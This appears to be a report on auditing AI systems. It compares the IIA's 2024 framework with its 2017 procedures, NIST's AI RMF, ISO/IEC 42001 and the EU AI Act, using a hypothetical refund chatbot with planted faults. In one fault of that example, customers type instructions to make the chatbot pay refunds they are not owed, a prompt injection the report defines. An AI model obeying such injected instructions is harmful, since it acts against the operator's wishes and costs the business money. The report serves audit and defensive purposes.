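Suppose a clothing retailer's marketing department buys a customer-service chatbot from a supplier. The chatbot is based on a large language model and can pay refunds of up to $50 without human approval. It has five faults that the retailer does not know about:

- It sometimes tells customers that they have 60 days to return goods, when the policy is 30.
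- Customers who type certain instructions can make it pay refunds they are not owed.
- It turns down more valid refund requests in Spanish than in English.
- The supplier changes the model without notice.
- The contract contains no right to audit, and nobody at the retailer has read the supplier's SOC report, which describes weak access controls.

An auditor using the 2024 checklist asks several departments about AI, learns of the chatbot and has it added to the inventory. The auditor then finds that no executive is responsible for it, the contract has no audit clause and nobody has read the SOC report. Asking how the retailer monitors the supplier would probably also reveal the model changes.

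The auditor next asks how the retailer tests the chatbot. The supplier tested it before launch, and service managers now check customer ratings every week. A strict auditor would call this inadequate, but a lenient one might mark the item as done. The ratings would not expose the false promise, because customers are pleased to hear that they have 60 days. Neither auditor learns about that promise, the refund trick or the problem in Spanish, because the checklist does not require them to read any conversations.

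The 2017 procedures produce almost the opposite result. They include no inventory, so the auditor has to know about the chatbot already. But they have the auditor review the audit trail of refund decisions, sample the raw inputs, and check whether managers compare the chatbot's results with what happened. Part III also has auditors review AI outputs and the meaning that people took from them, in the IIA's somewhat vague phrase. An auditor who compared a reasonable number of answers with the returns policy would notice the 60-day promise.

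The refund trick is harder to catch. If it occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including it. Auditors would probably also miss the problem in Spanish, because the 2017 papers do not tell them to compare results between groups. They would probably overlook the supplier's contract and SOC report too. The IIA wrote in Part II that auditors should be able to judge whether AI suppliers are competent, but it gave no procedure for doing so.

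The checklist is thus better for finding faults in how the retailer manages the chatbot, and the older procedures for finding faults in what the chatbot does. A team would do much better with both than with either alone, but it would still have to try to trick the chatbot into paying a refund and to submit the same requests in both languages, because neither version includes these tests.

### Missing risks and a faulty definition

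The 2024 text does not use the common names for two of the chatbot's faults. The false returns policy is a hallucination, an untrue statement that a model presents as fact. The refund trick is a prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into a model's input to make it act against its operator's wishes. The IIA lists misinformation as a risk, which is close to hallucination, but it has only general security controls for prompt injection. A penetration test of the retailer's network would not necessarily include typing instructions to the chatbot.

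The IIA also does not mention AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting in other software, as this chatbot does when it pays refunds. The framework's advice on access covers what people can reach. With an agent, auditors must also ask what the system itself can reach, how much it can spend and which actions need a person's approval. The 2017 papers came slightly closer with Part II's warning about systems that override rules or work together unnoticed, but the IIA dropped that warning.

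A more basic problem is that the glossary defines AI as an advanced computer system that simulates human abilities based on a predetermined set of rules. The IIA took this definition from a glossary by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, but ISACA's *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already noted that AI does not always follow predefined rules.

Machine learning does not fit the definition well. People write the procedure that trains a model, and the computer follows it exactly, so in a narrow sense there are predetermined rules. But the rules that connect a customer's question to the chatbot's answer come from data, and nobody writes them. The IIA's entry on machine learning describes algorithms that grow more accurate as they receive more data, and its entry on large language models describes values that the model changes as it learns. Its entry on chatbots, however,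 describes them as working from precalculated key phrases, which fits an older kind of program than ChatGPT.

The framework's introduction has a better definition, which includes the ability to learn from experience. The difference matters in practice because, as the IIA notes, many organisations' policies do not define AI. If the retailer copied the glossary definition, the marketing department could argue that its chatbot was not AI and leave it out of the inventory.

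## NIST, ISO and the EU AI Act, and the framework's use since 2024

### The outside sources it cites

Auditors who need more detail than the IIA's checklist provides can turn to the other guidance the IIA recommends. The most important is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. The IIA describes the AI RMF's purpose in a glossary and suggests it to risk managers in particular, but does not explain its contents. The IIA also cites COBIT, COSO, the British security guidelines and the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

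The September 2024 text mentions neither the EU's AI Act nor any AI standard from ISO and IEC, which jointly write international standards for information technology. The IIA had described the draft Act in its August 2023 brief, including its banned uses, its requirements for high-risk systems and its fines of up to 6% of yearly revenue. The Act came into force in August 2024, a month before the updated framework came out. The IIA has members in more than 170 countries, so it had some reason to leave regional law out of a general text, but European auditors have to learn about the Act elsewhere.

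The IIA does not appear to have published a mapping between its framework and any of these texts. The comparisons below are therefore this report's own, and auditors might match some items differently.

### NIST's four functions

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve under them. The IIA's governance and management domains cover much of the same material.

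| NIST function | Closest part of the IIA framework | What NIST adds |
|---|---|---|
| Govern: set policies, roles and accountability | Governance domain; policies and leadership in the first line | Procedures for retiring systems safely |
| Map: establish what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | AI inventory, project objectives, risk identification | A record of the system's limits and of how people will oversee its output |
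| Measure: test the system and track its risks | A testing approach for before and after launch | Separate evaluations of safety, security, fairness, privacy and other qualities |
| Manage: rank risks and act on them | Risk ratings and the four responses | A decision on whether to go ahead at all, and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves |

The widest gap between the NIST and IIA frameworks is in measurement. NIST places 22 of its 72 outcomes under "measure", while only one of the IIA's 58 checklist items about the organisation covers testing the system itself.

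If the retailer had evaluated its refund chatbot's fairness, as NIST recommends, it might have noticed that the chatbot turned down more valid requests in Spanish. A security evaluation might have uncovered the refund trick. Neither evaluation would be certain to find the problem, because NIST does not specify which groups to compare, which attacks to try or how many errors are too many. For example, a team could test for differences by age, find none and not test for differences by language.

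The IIA's internal audit domain has almost no counterpart in the NIST framework. The closest is an outcome under "measure" that calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. NIST does not say whom these people should report to, and the IIA's framework is strongest on this point. An audit team could sensibly take its criteria from NIST and its division of roles from the IIA.

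### What ISO means by an internal audit

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes an organisation uses to direct its AI work. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence in Practice* (Doong and Ramli, 2025) describes it as the first certifiable standard of this kind. An outside body can check an organisation against it and issue a certificate.

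The standard requires internal audits of any organisation that wants that certificate. Under clause 9.2, the organisation must audit its management system at planned intervals to check whether it meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether it works in practice. Each audit needs objectives, criteria and a scope. The organisation must choose impartial auditors, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records as evidence.

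The idea of internal audit in clause 9.2 is looser than the IIA's. A quality manager from another department or a hired consultant could do the audit, and the clause does not require a report to the board. A company can therefore meet it without an internal audit function in the IIA's sense.

A completed IIA checklist would not satisfy the ISO/IEC 42001 clause on internal audits. It does not include the standard's requirements as criteria, or record how the organisation chose impartial auditors or how often they audit. This is fairly simple to fix, because the IIA's professional standards already require objectives, criteria and a scope for each engagement. An audit team that follows them can add the ISO/IEC 42001 requirements to its criteria and keep most of its usual paperwork. The certificate would still cover only how the organisation manages AI, so it would not establish that a particular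 chatbot gives correct answers.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act is binding law, and it puts its heaviest duties on systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Tortosa Illana and colleagues list recruitment among the high-risk uses, including software that filters applications. An AI tool that a company uses to screen job applicants in the EU is therefore likely to be high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider that develops the system, but the company using it, which the Act calls the deployer, also has duties. Breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

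| Subject | What the Act requires | Closest checklist item | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider manages risks to health, safety and rights throughout the system's life, and tests it against thresholds set in advance | A periodic AI risk assessment that includes ethical and social consequences | The thresholds, and test results to compare with them |
| Data | The provider uses relevant and sufficiently representative data and examines it for bias; a deployer that controls the input data keeps it relevant and representative too | Understanding the governance, access and processing controls for input data | Whether the data represents the people who apply |
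| Logging | The system records events automatically, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | None | The logs |
| Human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer gives that job to competent people with the authority to do it | None; the checklist only has an executive overseeing AI projects | Who these people are, and whether they can overrule the tool |

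The gap on logging may be an editing slip. In Part 3 the IIA lists four qualities that an AI project should have: transparency, explainability, responsibility and auditability. It discusses audit logs under auditability, but the matching checklist item includes only the other three qualities. An auditor who works only from the checklist will therefore miss the advice on logs.

Three other items do concern the law. The legal and compliance teams should monitor regulation, each project should define its legal requirements, and reports should cover compliance. These items could lead a diligent auditor to consider the AI Act, but someone could also complete all three by producing only a list of duties and a report claiming that the company had met them.

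To test human oversight properly, the auditor would have to pick some rejected applicants, trace each rejection through the logs and find out who could have reversed it. Suppose the logs show that one recruiter confirmed 4,000 rejections, spent about three seconds on each and never overruled the tool. The company could truthfully answer yes to a checklist-style question about whether it has assigned someone to oversee the system, even though the oversight is practically worthless.

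An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The 24-month transition period that Tortosa Illana and colleagues give is therefore out of date. The delay is a poor reason to put off the audit work, though, because a three-year contract for a screening tool signed today will still be running in December 2027, so the company needs to negotiate access to logs and test results now.

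### What the IIA has published since

The September 2024 text is still the current edition. The IIA wrote in it that the framework would need periodic updates, but the IIA's web page *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing* listed no newer version in July 2026. Seeuws (2026) set out the IIA's publishing plans in *IPPF Update* in March and did not include a revision. Those plans also omitted an AI tool that the IIA released in August, so a revision may still be on the way.

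Seeuws's plans also show that AI has a lower formal status than some other subjects. The IIA issues "Topical Requirements", which set baseline criteria that auditors must follow when they give assurance on a particular risk. The one on cybersecurity is already in effect, and others cover organisational behaviour and resilience. AI does not have one and was not among the planned subjects, so auditors still choose their own criteria for it.

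What the IIA has added is a set of four questionnaires, the *AI Framework Support Tools*. The IIA describes their purposes as follows:

- Audit committee members use one to judge whether internal audit's plan covers AI properly.
- Risk managers use one to assess how well the organisation's managers identify, evaluate and monitor AI risks.
- Internal auditors use one to assess the board's oversight of AI.
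- Internal auditors use another to learn how managers assess, control and report AI risks.

The questionnaire for audit committees is probably the most useful addition, because a board cannot use the 2024 checklist to check on its auditors. But only IIA members can download the tools, so many directors and risk managers will depend on their auditors for copies. This is slightly awkward because the questionnaire is meant for examining the auditors' own plan.

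The IIA labels its August 2026 tool, *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors*, as a support tool for the framework, but it is about auditors' own use of chatbots. It warns of hallucination by name. One sample prompt asks a chatbot for five tests of a purchasing control, each with an objective, test type, evidence to gather and sample size. The 2024 checklist lacks these details. An auditor could adapt the prompt to request tests of an AI system, but would have to check the result carefully because the IIA also warns that such output may be fabricated.

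The IIA's advice on AI agents has come mostly through sponsors and consultancies. *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance*, a sponsored IIA article from September 2025, quotes an interviewee who wants companies to watch which systems an agent can reach so that it does not spread, for example, sensitive personnel records. The IIA states in the article that it is not formal guidance. *Agentic AI*, a sponsored IIA webinar from June 2026, told auditors that it was not too early to start thinking about agents. This was cautious advice, since companies were already using agents for substantial work by then. The IIA's *CAE Bulletin* (2026) passed on the consultancy RSM's views, but these concern agents that help with audits.

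In February 2026 COSO, which the IIA sponsors jointly with four accounting and finance bodies, released formal guidance that applies its internal control framework to generative AI (COSO, 2026). An auditor who follows the IIA's 2024 reference to COSO can now find more specific material than the IIA had in mind.

### How many audit functions audit AI

Surveys provide much better evidence of how auditors use AI than of how often they audit it. In a May 2026 webinar poll of 161 chief audit executives, Gartner (2026) found that 93% of audit functions used AI to some extent, while 60% had no formal AI strategy. Webinar attendees may be more interested in AI than their colleagues, so the 93% may be high. The IIA and the software company AuditBoard surveyed 373 senior audit leaders in North America in late 2025, and 83% expected their function to use AI more over the next year. These percentages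 don't show whether any respondent's function had audited an AI system.

Between April and June 2025, the Internal Audit Foundation, the IIA's research arm, surveyed audit leaders in 131 countries and territories and received 4,073 responses. It asked them to choose their organisation's five biggest risks and the five areas that took most of their audit time and effort. According to the IIA's *New Report Reveals Geopolitical Uncertainty and Digital Disruption Risks on the Rise*, 48% listed digital disruption among the five biggest risks, but only 32% listed it among the five areas that took the most audit work.

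The 32% figure could overstate or understate the share of functions auditing AI. The category includes AI but is wider, so a function that spent the year on a new payments platform might have chosen it. A team that audited one chatbot, however, would probably not rank the subject among its five biggest. The 16-point gap suggests that audit work lags behind concern about new technology. Money may be part of the reason. The IIA's *2026 Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) found that more North American organisations reported cuts to audit budgets and staff in 2025 than in the year before.

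Doong and Ramli looked at the question in more detail through a single online focus group of about 90 minutes with six senior internal auditors from different Malaysian industries. They deliberately chose people from organisations that had adopted or considered AI, but only one of the six, a vice president in financial services, had AI in the audit scope.

The count depends on what qualifies as auditing AI. The researchers recorded one manufacturing auditor as having no AI in scope, although the auditor said the team covered AI within audits of related systems, such as supply chain automation. They also recorded a car industry auditor as neither auditing nor exploring AI, yet quoted that auditor as saying they worked closely with the company's AI team before it finalised a tool.

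The participant from financial services had built an audit programme, but it took years. An auditor at a technology company postponed the work because the company's outside partner, a Big Four accounting firm, admitted that it was not confident auditing AI. The IIA's advice to hire specialists therefore looks optimistic, at least in Malaysia.

### Whether auditors use this framework

Evidence that auditors examine AI does not show that they use the IIA's framework. Doong and Ramli's participants named ISACA, NIST and ISO as their references and did not mention the IIA's framework in the published quotations, though they did want more training from the IIA. This is weak evidence that auditors neglect the framework, because only two people made the published remarks about frameworks, and the researchers had named ISACA and NIST as examples in their research questions.

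Tortosa Illana and colleagues updated their work programme after May 2024, when the IIA's revised structure was already public, but kept the 2017 components. George Barham, who helped write the revised framework, contributed to their paper. This suggests that the older components remained useful to people who knew the revision.

There is even less evidence on whether the framework works. A fair test would be to give several audit teams the same AI system with known faults, have only some of them use the framework, and compare what each team found. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so for now the case for the framework depends on a close reading of it and on the IIA's experience with other kinds of audit.

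### Companies that build AI

The IIA wrote the framework mainly for organisations that use AI. It also covers in-house development, but frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, face very different risks.

Dangerous abilities can emerge in an AI model unpredictably and go unnoticed, and it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that internal auditors could find risk management practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett had already suggested how AI companies could divide risk management among the three lines in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). Schuett accepted that following established practice might not be enough, but considered it an obvious first step.

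The IIA's division of roles suits AI developers well, but much of its other advice does not. The framework's glossary defines a risk as something that threatens the achievement of an objective, so a developer whose objective is to release the best model could easily treat a slow safety test as the risk. The framework's example of a solution to the black-box problem is to change supplier, which doesn't help a developer that is itself the supplier. The framework also contains nothing on testing for dangerous abilities, protecting a trained model's files from theft, or deciding whether to release the model.

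Internal auditors could still use ordinary methods to check whether the company ran every test it committed to in its safety policy, whether the results arrived before the release decision, and whether managers changed a threshold after seeing a score. It is much harder to judge whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability. That takes specialists, and many of the best already work on the company's own safety tests. The IIA's 12-month rule would also generally prevent anyone who moved from the safety testing team to internal audit from assessing that team's work right away.

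Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

Neither measure creates the function that Schuett proposed. A safety team that tests models and advises on their risks is part of the second line, and so part of management. Outside auditors are more independent, but they may know the company less well and depend more on what it chooses to show them. An internal audit function could check the safety team's work throughout the year and report to the board. Large listed companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, already have internal audit teams that could do this if they had the technical staff.

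Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the outside auditors. Until the standards appear, the auditors can determine what a company did, but they will have to find or write their own criteria for judging whether it was enough.
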